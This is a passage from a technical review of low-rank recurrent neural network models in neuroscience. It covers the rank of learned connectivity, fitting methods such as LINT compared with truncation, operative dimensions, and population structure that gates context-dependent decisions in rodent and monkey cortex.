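where k is the trial and only the strengths c change. The smallest R for which this is exact is the array's tensor rank. Low tensor rank is a stricter condition than low rank on every trial. If a network's only component had new, independent vectors on each of 100 trials, every matrix would have rank one but the array would have tensor rank 100.

Pellegrino and colleagues also extended the theory beyond steady states. In a non-linear network, the gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each moment in time. In each product, the selection vector is the pattern of firing rates φ(x), and the output vector is the adjoint, which measures how much a small push to each neuron at that moment would change the final error. They proved that the r-th singular value of the gradient is at most the r-th singular value of the adjoint times the largest singular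 value of the firing rates, and that the same bound holds with the adjoint and the firing rates swapped. The gradient is therefore close to low-rank if either the firing rates or the adjoint are close to low-dimensional. In their simulations, the singular values of both fell roughly exponentially, even in a chaotic network.

This connects two of the three properties, since low-dimensional activity is one reason each weight update has low rank. However, the bound applies to a single gradient and does not limit the rank of the sum of successive gradients.

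For linear networks, they could bound the accumulated change as well. If the initial matrix has rank R and the network has m inputs and d outputs, the results are:

| Quantity | Upper bound | Example with R = 3, m = d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the first gradient | R + 1 | 4 |
| Rank of the connectivity on any trial | 2R + m + d | 10 |
| Tensor rank over all of training | (2R + m + d)² | 100 |

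The second bound is the number of available directions: the R initial output vectors, the R initial selection vectors, the input vectors and the readout vectors. With no initial connections, one input and one output, this bound is two, the same limit as above. With a random initial matrix, R equals N and the bounds exceed the number of neurons, so they don't explain why changes to random weights have low rank.

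Pellegrino and colleagues trained a dense network to push a simulated hand toward a target, then added a sideways force for 100 trials and removed it. The initial training changed the weights by a matrix of rank three. The much smaller weight changes in response to the force had tensor rank two and used different directions. A model fitted only to the network's activity stopped improving at five components, the sum of the two ranks.

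They then fitted the model to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of a macaque that learned to reach in a force field. Five components predicted held-out activity about as well as a model whose weights could change freely from trial to trial. But a network with constant weights explained only about 5 percent less of the variance, which weakens this evidence. They also assumed that external inputs were identical on all trials of the same type, so the model could account for most remaining changes in activity only through the connections.

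### A low-rank part inside a random matrix

If training adds a few components to a random matrix, the overlaps between those components no longer determine all the dynamics. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix of strength g are spread evenly over a disc of radius g around zero in the complex plane. A low-rank part leaves most of them inside the disc but can add a few outside it, called outliers. For one component m nᵀ/N, a standard identity for determinants shows that every outlier λ satisfies

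λ = o₀ + o₁/λ + o₂/λ² + …, with oₖ = (1/N) nᵀJ₀ᵏm.

The first term, o₀, is the ordinary overlap of m and n. The next, o₁, is the overlap of n with the pattern that m becomes after passing once through the random connections, and so on.

If the two parts are independent, as Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic assume, all terms except o₀ vanish in a large network, so the outlier equals the overlap if the overlap is larger than g. The random part still adds irregular input to every neuron, which lowers the average gain. For example, a component with an overlap of 2 settles where the input currents have a standard deviation of 1.34 across neurons. Without random connections, this means κ = ±1.34. With random connections of strength 0.8, part of this spread comes from J₀, and the stable states move to about ±1.21. The component otherwise works as before, and any other random matrix of the same strength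 would have the same effect.

If the two parts are correlated, this is no longer true. Suppose m and n are perpendicular but n is proportional to J₀m, scaled so that o₁ = 2.25. The other terms vanish in a large network, so λ² = 2.25 and a single component produces two outliers, at 1.5 and −1.5. Activity along the eigenvector for 1.5 grows until the neurons saturate, which gives the network two stable states. The component has no self-feedback on its own. It sustains activity only because the random connections turn its output pattern m into a pattern aligned with its selection vector n. Replacing J₀ with another random matrix removes both outliers and the two stable states.

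Training creates such correlations automatically, since J₀ shapes both vectors of each update. Schuessler and colleagues point out that their shuffling result agrees with an earlier paper from the same group, *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure* (2020), which showed the amplification in a model without learning. We therefore also need to know J₀ to interpret the components of ΔJ in a trained network.

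### How much structure does a trained circuit need?

The balance between random and learned connections can vary widely even among networks that perform the same task. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues control this balance in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (2026) with a parameter γ that scales down the network's output. When γ is close to zero, training the readout weights is enough to solve the task, and the recurrent connections remain random. A larger γ makes the readout too weak to solve the task alone, so training has to restructure the recurrent connections as well.

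They first trained networks of 2,500 neurons to produce one period of a sine wave and then let them run for four more periods. The networks reproduced the trained period with low error at all settings. When γ was small, their activity after that period was chaotic and high-dimensional. When γ exceeded a threshold that increased with g, they kept oscillating. The restructuring appeared in the eigenvalues as a complex pair that moved out of the disc as γ increased, while the disc itself remained. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the activity occupies, first rose with γ and then fell toward two. The networks could therefore reproduce the trained period without low-dimensional activity or strong outliers, but they needed both to continue the oscillation.

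In their second task, networks of 1,024 neurons had to reproduce the activity of eight arm muscles, recorded while a monkey made 27 different reaches. The networks again did this accurately at all settings, although the error was somewhat higher when g and γ were both small. Several pairs of outliers appeared as γ increased. Removing single outliers, especially those with large imaginary parts, considerably increased the error, while removing single eigenvalues from the disc had almost no effect. The random part as a whole still matters, because shuffling J₀ in the 2020 experiments, which changed all of it at once, did impair performance.

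Clark and colleagues then compared the networks with recordings from the monkey's motor and premotor cortex. Networks with random recurrent connections matched the neural activity poorly. The match improved steeply as γ rose from zero, and for most networks with g above 1 it was best at a γ of about 0.1. Larger values did not improve the match and sometimes worsened it. Single-neuron responses were also most realistic at intermediate values of γ. Clark and colleagues conclude that motor cortex may be largely random, with a small amount of learned structure.

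The learned part can matter even when it is small in every weight. In their theory, it changes each weight by order 1/N, whereas the random weights have a typical size of g/√N. With 1,024 neurons and g = 1, these are roughly 0.001 and 0.03. The small changes can produce outliers because they are coordinated across the whole matrix.

Clark and colleagues say that these results suggest connectivity consisting of a random matrix plus a low-rank correction. They did not truncate the learned part to measure its rank. Their training method makes such a test harder because it adds noise and shrinks the weights until the network retains no trace of its initial matrix. The comparison with the brain also relies on one monkey's neural activity, not its connections, and other combinations of random and structured connectivity might match that activity equally well.

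### Can the trained matrix itself have low rank?

One recent result concerns the full trained matrix. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, studied networks in which inhibitory units divide the input to excitatory ones. Neuroscientists call this operation divisive normalization and have observed it in many brain areas. They measured effective rank as the number of components needed to capture 99 percent of the sum of squared singular values. The networks had to track an angle from its rate of change, and with 256 units of each kind they reached these values:

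| Network | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| With divisive inhibition | 35–38 |
| With subtractive inhibition | 51–52 |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | 240–241 |
| LSTM | 244 |

The effective rank of the LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) grew in proportion to their size, while the effective rank of the divisive networks grew much more slowly. Gu and colleagues suggest that division causes the difference by reducing weight updates to strongly inhibited neurons, which would confine learning to fewer directions. They describe this link as heuristic. Dividing the rows of a single outer product by positive numbers leaves its rank at one, so any effect on rank must come from how updates at different times combine.

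The initial weights offer another explanation. GRUs and LSTMs started from random weights with mean zero, and a purely random matrix of the same shape already has an effective rank of about 245, so their high values may be weak evidence about the effect of training. The divisive network started from positive weights close to 1/256. If the spread Gu and colleagues give is a standard deviation, these weights varied by only about 6 percent, and a single component accounted for more than 99 percent of the total before training. Training would then have raised the effective rank from 1 to about 36 instead of lowering it. Gu and colleagues don't report the effective rank before training, which would settle the question.

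Their own comparisons also count against division as the main cause. The effective rank of the subtractive network, which has no division, also grew slowly with size. ORGaNICs, an older type of network that uses divisive normalization, had a much higher effective rank that grew in proportion to size.

Effective rank also does not measure how many components a task requires. Gu and colleagues trained divisive networks with 128 units of each kind, and the effective rank after training was 23 or 24. When they constrained the weights to be products of narrow matrices, the effective rank was only about 4, and the networks performed almost as well.

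## How well can a low-rank network stand in for a trained dense one?

The constrained networks of Gu and colleagues show that a trained matrix can contain many more components than its task requires. Researchers have two main ways to find a low-rank substitute for a dense network. Truncation keeps only the components of the dense network's connectivity matrix with the largest singular values. Fitting trains a new low-rank network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the dense network's activity. Fitting has needed far fewer components than truncating the same dense networks, but a fitted network only has to match the activity in the sampled trials.

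### The fitting procedure

In 2022, Valente and colleagues introduced a fitting method, LINT (Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories). They first tested it on networks that were themselves low-rank, where it recovered the effective connectivity well in three of four tasks. They then applied it to dense networks of 512 neurons, in these steps:

1. Train a dense network on a task, run it on 800 trials, and store the activity of every neuron at every time step.
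2. Create a rank-one network with the same number of neurons and random entries in m, n and the input vectors. Give it the same inputs as the dense network.
3. Compute the squared error in the firing rates, L = Σ [φ(xᵢ(t)) − φ(x̂ᵢ(t))]², where x is the input current in the dense network and x̂ the current in the fit. The sum covers all trials, neurons and time steps.
4. Use backpropagation to adjust m, n and the input vectors so that L falls, for 500 passes through the trials.
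5. Repeat with rank two, three and so on until another component barely improves the match.
6. Compare the two networks on 800 new trials. Then attach the dense network's readout weights to the fit and check whether it performs the task.

Each neuron in the fitted network has to match the corresponding neuron in the dense network. With four inputs, a rank-one fit has 6 × 512 = 3,072 adjustable parameters, while the dense connectivity matrix has about 85 times as many entries.

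The error measures differences in firing rates, so wrong currents in saturated neurons add little to it. A current of 4 instead of 3 changes the rate by less than 0.005, while a current of 1 instead of 0 changes it by 0.76.

The last step checks the network's output, which L does not measure. The output is a weighted sum of the firing rates, so it would be correct if the rates matched perfectly. But real matches are imperfect, and the readout may depend on a pattern that makes up only a small part of the activity. A fit could miss this pattern and still have a low error.

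LINT reproduces given trajectories but does not model random variation between trials. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) describes a later method that includes noise in the fitted network, again on the assumption that the noise acts only along the output vectors.

### How many components the fits needed

In the context-dependent decision task, rank-one fits reproduced the activity of the dense networks accurately, and adding components improved the match only slightly. The rank-one fits also performed the task correctly with the original readout attached. When Valente and colleagues truncated the trained matrices instead, they needed four or five components for a comparable match.

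Although the fitted network has rank one, its activity can occupy five dimensions. The two signals and two context cues each add one, and the recurrent connections generate the fifth, along m. The collective variable for this direction adds up the evidence from the relevant signal, and its sign gives the choice. Valente and colleagues had not specified in advance which direction should represent the choice.

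The delayed match-to-sample task, in which each of the two stimuli is of type A or B, required two components. Valente and colleagues used the rank-two fit to work out how one dense network solves the task. Without input, the two collective variables follow a vector field with four stable states. During the pause, the activity stays in one state if the first stimulus was A and in another if it was B. If a second A follows the first, the activity moves to a third state, which signals a match. If a second B follows the first, the activity stays where it is, because the state for B also signals a match. The fourth state signals a non-match.

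The stimuli cause these moves by temporarily changing the vector field. While stimulus A is present, only two of the four stable states remain, and while B is present, only the other two do. Valente and colleagues projected the dense network's activity onto the two output vectors of the fit and found that it relied on the same four states. An ordinary principal component analysis had already revealed the states, but not how the stimuli move the network between them.

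Both tasks require little memory, so Valente and colleagues also tested LINT on the K-back task. The network receives up to 12 stimuli, each +1 or −1, and must then report the K-th most recent one. This requires tracking the last K stimuli, which can occur in 2ᴷ combinations. For K from 2 to 6, fits of rank K reproduced both the activity and the performance of the dense networks. The required rank therefore grew linearly with K, while the number of combinations grew from 4 to 64.

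In low-rank networks trained directly on the K-back task, rank K again seemed both necessary and sufficient. But K is not a logical minimum, because one variable could in principle store the whole sequence, as a single number stores many digits, if each new stimulus shrank the old value to a third and then added +1 or −1. The sixth most recent stimulus would then contribute only 1/243 as much as the latest one, so a little noise would erase it. The finding that the required rank grows linearly with K applies to networks that learned the task with noise in every neuron.

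### Fitting only some of the neurons

Brain recordings capture only some neurons. To imitate this, Valente and colleagues fitted networks to random subsets of a dense network's neurons, using the context-dependent decision task. With all neurons available, fits with unconstrained connectivity were slightly more accurate than rank-one fits. As the subsets shrank, the unconstrained fits got worse, while the rank-one fits still performed well with about 1 percent of the neurons. Rank-two fits had a similar advantage in the delayed match-to-sample task.

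Despite this robustness, we may not be able to recover the original loadings from a few neurons. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers the idealized case where we know the exact loadings of the observed neurons. Even then, dynamics reconstructed from a very sparse sample can differ greatly from the true ones, because the feedback to each collective variable is an average over all neurons. If we estimate that average from ten random neurons, the typical error is about 32 percent of the spread between neurons, compared with 3 percent for a thousand.

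A fit can avoid this error by changing the loadings of the observed neurons so that they supply the feedback the missing neurons provided. Its trajectories can then be accurate even though its loadings differ from those of the original network.

### Why truncation fails where a fit succeeds

A singular value measures the largest recurrent input that a component could produce from firing rates of a given size. What the component actually contributes also depends on which rates occur. In terms of the singular values s and the singular vectors u and v, the recurrent input is

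Jφ(x) = s₁(v₁ᵀφ(x))u₁ + s₂(v₂ᵀφ(x))u₂ + …

A component with a large singular value contributes nothing if its right singular vector v is perpendicular to all firing rates that occur during the task, and many components with small singular values can together have a substantial effect.

Suppose a task produces a single pattern of firing rates, scaled to length one. The largest component has a singular value of 2, but its v is perpendicular to the pattern, so it contributes no input. Fifty other components have singular values of 0.3, and the pattern overlaps equally with each of their v vectors. Each of the fifty contributes an input of length 0.3/√50, or about 0.04, and together they produce an input of length 0.3. Truncation to rank one would remove all of this input because it keeps only the largest component. One new component could replace all fifty, with the pattern of rates as its selection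 vector and their combined input as its output vector. A fit can find such a component because it doesn't have to choose among the existing ones.

Random initial weights make truncation harder. The singular values of a large random matrix of strength g range from zero to about 2g. In their main test of context-dependent decisions, Valente and colleagues started training with g = 0.1, so the random components had singular values of at most about 0.2 and the learned components could be distinguished from them. With stronger initial weights, truncation needed many more components, but the low-rank fits remained accurate.

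Truncation can also remove random connections that the low-rank part depends on. In the network described in the previous section, m and n are perpendicular, and activity persists only because the random connections turn m into a pattern aligned with n. For g = 0.8, truncating this network to rank one leaves a component close to m nᵀ/N. Its two vectors have almost no overlap, so it cannot sustain activity, and both stable states disappear. A rank-one fit could preserve these states by using new output and selection vectors that overlap directly.

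Schuessler and colleagues needed only a few components because they truncated just the change that training made to the connectivity. But their truncated networks still contained the full random matrix from before training, so a few collective variables cannot describe them exactly.

### Finding the directions that a dense network uses

A dense network's connectivity matrix may contain a small usable part, even if its singular values don't show where. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, looked for this part in networks of 100 neurons. They trained 20 networks on a context-dependent decision task and 20 on producing sine waves whose frequency depended on the input. Fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95 percent of the variance in activity. But when they tested one example network from each task,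 they had to keep 88 components of the connectivity matrix for the decision task and 86 for the sine wave task to bring the output error within four times that of the intact network.

Adding components sometimes made performance worse. In one decision network truncated to 60 components, two kinds of trials correctly ended in opposite choices. With 61, both ended in the same choice. The 61st component substantially changed the dynamics only in the region that the activity crosses at the start of a trial. That change sent the activity the wrong way, and the later dynamics did not correct it.

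Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by their effect on the dynamics at states that the network actually visits. If a is a vector of length one, removing its direction from the output side of the matrix gives

Ĵ = J − a aᵀJ.

At a state x, this changes the network's next step by an amount proportional to |aᵀJφ(x)|. The change is largest if a points along Jφ(x), which is the recurrent input at that state. Krause and colleagues computed this direction at about 120 states along the network's average trajectories and scaled each direction by the size of its effect. They then applied a singular value decomposition to the whole collection. This gave them a ranked list of perpendicular directions q₁, q₂ and so on, which they call operative dimensions. The first k of them define a network of rank at most k:

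Jₖ = q₁q₁ᵀJ + q₂q₂ᵀJ + … + q_k q_kᵀJ.

Each term is a rank-one component whose output vector is q and whose selection vector is proportional to Jᵀq. Krause and colleagues also used a variant that removes directions from the selection side. By the same error criterion, the networks needed far fewer operative dimensions than singular components:

| Task | Singular components, one example network | Operative dimensions, output side | Operative dimensions, selection side |
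|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent decision | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

The operative dimensions were only weakly aligned with the leading singular vectors, which helps explain why truncation missed them. Krause and colleagues also rebuilt the matrix from the principal components of the activity, the directions in which it varied most, but they needed more of these than operative dimensions to reach the same performance.

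Fifteen components are still many more than the single component in the fits of Valente and colleagues. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the two groups used different network sizes, initial weights and criteria for success. Their methods also differ. Operative dimensions reuse parts of the existing matrix, whereas fitting can produce new output, selection and input vectors that work well together.

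The number of operative dimensions also depends on the task. It increased when Krause and colleagues trained networks to produce up to five sine waves at once instead of one.

The rebuilt network's performance also depends on which states are used to find the operative dimensions. Random states worked much worse than states from the network's own trajectories. When Krause and colleagues used only states from one context of the decision task, the rebuilt network performed poorly in the other context. Dimensions from trials with one choice worked comparatively well for the other choice, which suggests that the network reuses connectivity across choices but not across contexts. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that their method is designed to preserve the dynamics only at the sampled states.

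### What a good fit proves

Fits have the same limitation. To see why, suppose a dense network without noise performs a task with firing rates that stay within D dimensions. Let P be the matrix that projects any pattern of rates onto these dimensions. At every state the network visits, Pφ(x) = φ(x), and therefore

JPφ(x) = Jφ(x).

If we replace J with JP, the network follows exactly the same trajectories from the same starting points. JP has rank at most D, however the original connections are arranged. For the same reason, there can be at most D operative dimensions on the output side. So if the firing rates are low-dimensional, a low-rank substitute exists for the sampled trajectories.

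A good fit proves that a low-rank mechanism is sufficient to produce these trajectories, but not that the dense network uses that mechanism. The same limit applies when researchers impose low rank to choose among the many matrices that could explain a recording, as in *JEDI*. Low rank is then an assumption about the original network, and a good match doesn't confirm it.

For example, a network might have two components and an overlap matrix with rows (1.5, 0) and (0, −1.5). Component 1 amplifies activity along its output vector, while component 2 suppresses activity along its own. If κ₂ stays at zero in every trial, a fit with only component 1 reproduces every trial. But if we push the resting network along the output vector of component 2, the disturbance fades with a time constant of 0.4τ in the original and τ in the fit.

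Agreement in behavior is even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than agreement in activity. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy units with a chain of units that has no feedback. At a chosen response delay, both have exactly the same input-output relationship, so measuring only that relationship can't distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. If one unit remains unrecorded, however, very different mechanisms can produce identical data. LINT's neuron-by-neuron match is therefore more informative than a match in task performance, but it doesn't establish that the mechanisms are the same if some neurons are missing from the recording.

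### Stronger tests

New inputs are a more demanding test than new trials of the same task. Valente and colleagues used 800 test trials that followed the same rules as the training trials, so the results show that the fit didn't just memorize examples. The rank-two fit also predicts how the match-to-sample network would respond to three stimuli, or to longer or shorter ones. Valente and colleagues point out that such predictions are possible but don't report testing them.

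Connectivity that seems unimportant can matter when a network receives new inputs. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, dense networks learned to locate rewards by integrating a changing speed signal. Low-rank connectivity accounted for their dominant dynamics, but the networks needed high-rank connectivity to perform accurately and to generalize to new distributions of speed. A substitute that reproduced only the dominant dynamics would therefore not match the dense network's accuracy or generalization.

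*High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (Wan and Rosenbaum, 2025) shows that networks with low-rank structure often produce high-dimensional activity when external input varies in many directions. An experiment with only a few task inputs cannot show how a fitted low-rank network would respond to such input.

Perturbations push a network into states it doesn't reach during the task. Zhang's twin networks, for instance, matched the original's activity almost perfectly but diverged from it under the same stimulation. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar test on a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one population of neurons depends on input from another. A model without anatomical constraints largely missed this input and relied on recurrent connections that the circuit doesn't have. After a strong perturbation, it oscillated when it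 should not have, and its activity decayed at the wrong rate. Another model received a map of which connections exist between the two populations, but not their strengths. It recovered the signs and the pattern of strengths, and closely followed the circuit's return from the perturbation.

A fitted model can pass a perturbation test even if its individual weights are wrong. *CORNN* (2023) presents a fast method for fitting recurrent networks and tests it in cases where the fitted model makes wrong assumptions about the network that generated the data. One such model still reproduced the activity in a trial with a new perturbation, although its weights did not match the original connections. Its weights are best understood as functional connections, which account for the activity but do not correspond to synapses.

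The most direct test is to check a prediction from the fit in the dense network. LINT allows this because each neuron in the fit corresponds to one in the original. When Valente and colleagues silenced groups of neurons in a rank-one fit, silencing each group impaired performance in only one context, and silencing the same neurons in the dense network had the same effect. The fit used no data from silenced neurons, so this agreement is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than the match in activity alone.

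## What groups of neurons do low-rank fits reveal?

The neurons that Valente and colleagues silenced together had similar loadings in the rank-one fit. Researchers have long disagreed about whether brains contain such groups. Márton, Zhou and Rajan, in *Linking task structure and neural network dynamics*, contrast two findings. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland found no groups in the parietal cortex of rodents combining information from several senses. Each neuron there seemed to respond to its own random mixture of task variables. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues found distinct groups in the prefrontal cortex of rats discriminating odors.

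In *Complementary roles of dimensionality and population structure in neural computations* (2020; revised version in *Nature Neuroscience*, 2022), Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues propose that the task explains the difference. They used the mixture theory of Beiran and colleagues, in which rank and number of populations can be chosen separately, and looked for the smallest value of each that a task allows.

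### Drawing new neurons from the same statistics

To find the minimal rank, Dubreuil and colleagues trained ten networks at each rank from one to five on every task. They then tested how many populations the trained networks needed:

1. Place every neuron in loading space. In the context-dependent decision task, a rank-one network has seven coordinates per neuron: the loadings on m and n, on two signals and two context cues, and the readout weight.
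2. Fit one Gaussian distribution to the whole cloud, draw new loadings for all neurons from it, and build a new network.
3. Measure how well the new network performs the task.
4. If it fails, divide the neurons into clusters with a Gaussian mixture, fit a separate Gaussian to each cluster, and draw again. Add clusters until performance recovers.

A resampled network has the same means, variances and covariances as the original but none of its individual neurons. If it still works, those statistics are enough to perform the task. A conference poster, Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, lists the minimal values:

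| Task | What the network has to do | Minimal rank | Minimal number of populations | One population enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual decision | report the sign of a noisy signal | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Multisensory decision | combine two signals into one choice | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Parametric working memory | compare two stimuli separated by a pause | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Context-dependent decision | report one of two signals, chosen by a cue | 1 | 2 | no |
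| The same with n contexts | report one of n signals, chosen by a cue | 1 | n | no |
| Delayed match-to-sample | report whether two stimuli belong to the same category | 2 | 2 | no |
| Delayed non-match-to-sample | report whether they belong to different categories | 2 | 2 | no |

Rank and number of populations vary independently in this table. Working memory requires two components and one population, while context-dependent choice requires one component and two populations.

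Sampling errors alone don't explain why networks drawn from one population fail the context-dependent task. Any resampled network contains such errors, which could disrupt a sensitive task, but networks drawn from two populations perform this one despite them. The match-to-sample result is less direct because, after fitting the distributions, Dubreuil and colleagues retrained them before drawing networks. It therefore shows what two populations can achieve after further adjustment.

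The test is also harder to interpret in dense networks. Dubreuil and colleagues truncated the change that training made to the connectivity, resampled the result and added it back to the initial random weights. Resampling can impair a network even if the task needs no populations, because it also destroys the correlations between the learned components and the random weights. It impaired networks with weaker initial weights less.

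### Why a second population is sometimes unnecessary

The working memory task shows how much a single population can do. The network receives a stimulus f₁, then a pause, then a stimulus f₂, and has to report their difference. On the poster, one of the two collective variables is persistent and the other is transient. The persistent variable stores f₁ and later holds f₁ + f₂. The transient variable responds to f₁, fades during the pause, and then responds to f₂ alone. If both have the same scale, twice the transient variable minus the persistent one is

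2f₂ − (f₁ + f₂) = f₂ − f₁.

A fixed weighted sum is enough to solve the task, and none of the effective couplings has to change.

In the context-dependent task, no fixed weighted sum works, because the same signal must determine the choice in one context and have no effect in the other. Similarly, in the match-to-sample task, a second stimulus of type A must produce one response after an A and the opposite response after a B. Dubreuil and colleagues compare these tasks to the exclusive-or function, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

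### How a context cue switches between signals

In the context-dependent task, changes in gain switch which signal the network accumulates. For example, a rank-one network can have two equal populations. In population 1, the selection vector n has a covariance of 1 with the input vector of signal A and 0 with that of signal B. In population 2, the values are reversed. Both populations contribute to the same collective variable κ, which stores the accumulated evidence.

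The cue for context A spreads the input currents of population 2 over a wide range. Many of its neurons reach the flat parts of the hyperbolic tangent, and its average gain falls to 0.1, while that of population 1 stays at 0.9. The effective input couplings, each a fraction times a covariance times a gain, are then

½ × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45 for signal A and ½ × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 for signal B.

The cue for context B reverses the two gains. If m and n have a covariance of 2 in both populations, the feedback is ½ × 2 × 0.9 + ½ × 2 × 0.1 = 1 in either context. The network therefore keeps what it has accumulated, at least while κ is too small to change the gains.

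| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling of signal A, intact network | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Coupling of signal B, intact network | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Feedback, intact network | 1 | 1 |
| Coupling of signal A, population 1 silenced | 0 | 0 |
| Coupling of signal B, population 1 silenced | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Feedback, population 1 silenced | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Silencing population 1 removes signal A in context A, where the task requires it. It has a much smaller effect in context B, because the relevant coupling stays at 0.45 and stored evidence fades with a time constant of 10τ. The mechanism therefore predicts a specific loss in one context.

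The required difference in gain is large. For an average gain of 0.1, the input currents of a population must have a standard deviation of about 8, compared with about 0.35 for a gain of 0.9. A much smaller difference is enough if the network also uses subtraction. Suppose each population has a covariance of 1 with its own signal and −5/9 with the other. With gains of only 0.9 and 0.5, the coupling of the irrelevant signal is ½ × (0.5 − 5/9 × 0.9) = 0, while that of the relevant signal is about 0.31. Neither population has to shut down, but both contribute to the choice in each context.

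A single Gaussian population with mean-zero loadings has only one gain, so in a rank-one network the cue could not change the relative weight of the two signals. Márton and colleagues describe this as joint dynamics that the inputs modulate in unison.

The argument is weaker at higher rank, because the relative weight of the signals can change in a single population too. If signal A drives a component with a self-overlap of 0.95 and signal B drives one with no self-feedback, lowering the shared gain from 1 to 0.5 reduces the steady response to A by a factor of 21 but the response to B only by half. But at the lower gain neither component stores evidence for longer than about 2τ, so the network could hardly average out noise. Dubreuil and colleagues trained networks of rank above one on the context-dependent task, fitted one or two Gaussians, and retrained the fitted distributions to maximize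 performance. With one population, the networks still fell short of good accuracy.

### Switching the interaction between components

In the match-to-sample task, the gains change the coupling between two components. Dubreuil and colleagues describe a rank-two network with populations of 3,050 and 1,046 neurons. Stimulus A selectively changes the gain of the larger population, which gives κ₂ a negative influence on κ₁.

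As in the rank-one network with three stable states, a change in gain can reverse the sign of a coupling when the populations contribute to it with opposite signs. For example, if the larger population contains three quarters of the neurons and has a covariance of 2, and the smaller one has a covariance of −4, the effective coupling is 1.5G₁ − G₂. This is 0.4 when both gains are 0.8, and −0.5 if G₁ falls to 0.2 while G₂ stays the same.

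When its two variables have opposite influences on each other, the network oscillates for as long as the stimulus lasts. The oscillation moves the activity from one region of the plane to another. Where the activity ends up depends on where it started, so the first stimulus affects the response to the second. The dense network that Valente and colleagues analyzed with a rank-two fit handled the same task differently, with each stimulus leaving two of the four stable states in place. So even at the minimal rank, more than one mechanism can solve the same task.

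### Finding the same neurons in a dense network

Dubreuil and colleagues partly imposed this structure on their low-rank networks by letting training adjust only a few vectors. Valente and colleagues showed with their transfer test that the mechanism also occurs in a dense network. They clustered the neurons of a rank-one fit to a network trained on the context-dependent task and found three populations. Two had large loadings on the context cues. In each context, the cues moved these two populations to different positions on the curve φ and changed their gains in opposite ways.

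Valente and colleagues marked the same neurons in the dense network and plotted its own weights from the two context cues. The populations overlapped too much to tell apart. But the dense network's activity showed the same changes in gain, which can explain why silencing either population impaired performance in only one context.

The input weights of a dense network are probably a poor guide to its groups of neurons because a cue can also reach a neuron indirectly, through other neurons. The recurrent connections of a rank-one fit can only add input along m, so the fit has to represent any other indirect effect of the cue as direct input.

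Valente and colleagues conclude that the low-rank network was necessary to uncover the mechanism. Their comparison supports only the narrower claim that a plot of the context weights would not have revealed it. The gains in the dense network differ between contexts, so sorting its neurons by gain might have revealed the populations without a low-rank fit. They did not test this method, but a study of the rat brain used a closely related one.

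### Looking for the populations in auditory cortex

*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (Barbosa, Proville and colleagues, 2023) analyzes recordings from the primary auditory cortex and medial prefrontal cortex of rats, made for an earlier study. The rats heard a warbling tone of high or low pitch together with noise from the left or right. Pitch determined the correct response in one block of trials, and the noise's location determined it in the next.

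Barbosa and colleagues trained a rank-one network on a similar task. The weights of the two signals and the readout were random and fixed, so training changed only the recurrent connections and the context inputs. In the resampling test, the network needed at least three populations. Two of them each passed on one signal in one context, and the third, population 0, did not gate the signals this way.

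Connectivity and gain are not accessible in recordings of this kind, so Barbosa and colleagues looked for a visible sign of them. In the model, neurons that a cue pushes toward saturation fire more and have a lower gain. Each gating population should therefore fire less before the stimulus in the context whose signal it passes on. They sorted 130 neurons from the auditory cortex by this criterion and then measured how strongly each group's response to the sound separated the correct responses in the two contexts. They compared the result with groups of randomly chosen neurons:

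| Group | Neurons | Context-dependent output compared with random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fires less before the stimulus in location blocks | 48 | stronger (p = 0.03) |
| Fires less before the stimulus in pitch blocks | 36 | stronger (p = 0.004) |
| No significant difference | 46 | no detectable difference (p > 0.25) |

The result does not simply restate how they formed the groups, because the sorting used activity before the sound and the difference between contexts, while the test used activity during the sound and the difference between responses. But the evidence is moderate, since a p-value of 0.03 is not strong with three groups to test, and the pitch group did not differ significantly from population 0 in a direct comparison.

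In the prefrontal cortex, the same procedure found no robust gating, which fits the finding that prefrontal neurons encoded only the relevant feature, as if the selection had already happened. Barbosa and colleagues then designed a second model by hand, with two connected regions. The prefrontal region stores the context with a single population and sends it to the auditory region, which selects the signal and sends it back. The connections in each direction are fixed and form a single rank-one component. Barbosa and colleagues note that in a rat the context might reach the auditory cortex through the thalamus or the amygdala instead.

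The gating groups differed in how context modulated them, but they did not divide neurons by which of the two features they preferred, and most neurons responded to a mixture of both. This may help explain an apparent conflict with recordings from the monkey prefrontal cortex by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, which Valente discusses in his thesis. The monkeys performed a context-dependent decision task, and their neurons showed every combination of responses to motion, color, context and choice. This rules out specialized neurons for each variable, but populations that differ in their covariances need not form separate clusters in a plot of which variables each neuron responds to.

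Neurons can also appear to form functional groups when they don't, so response profiles alone cannot establish that a group has a separate function. Dubreuil and colleagues made the context cues five times stronger in a network trained on the multisensory task, which needs only one population. Some neurons moved toward saturation, and their responses to the signals now changed with context, as they do in networks that need more than one population. But silencing the most context-selective neurons reduced performance about as much as silencing randomly chosen ones.

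### Are the populations discrete?

A Gaussian mixture divides the neurons into as many clusters as its user requests, even if the cloud has no gaps. A variant of the worked example shows that the resampling test cannot rule out such a cloud.

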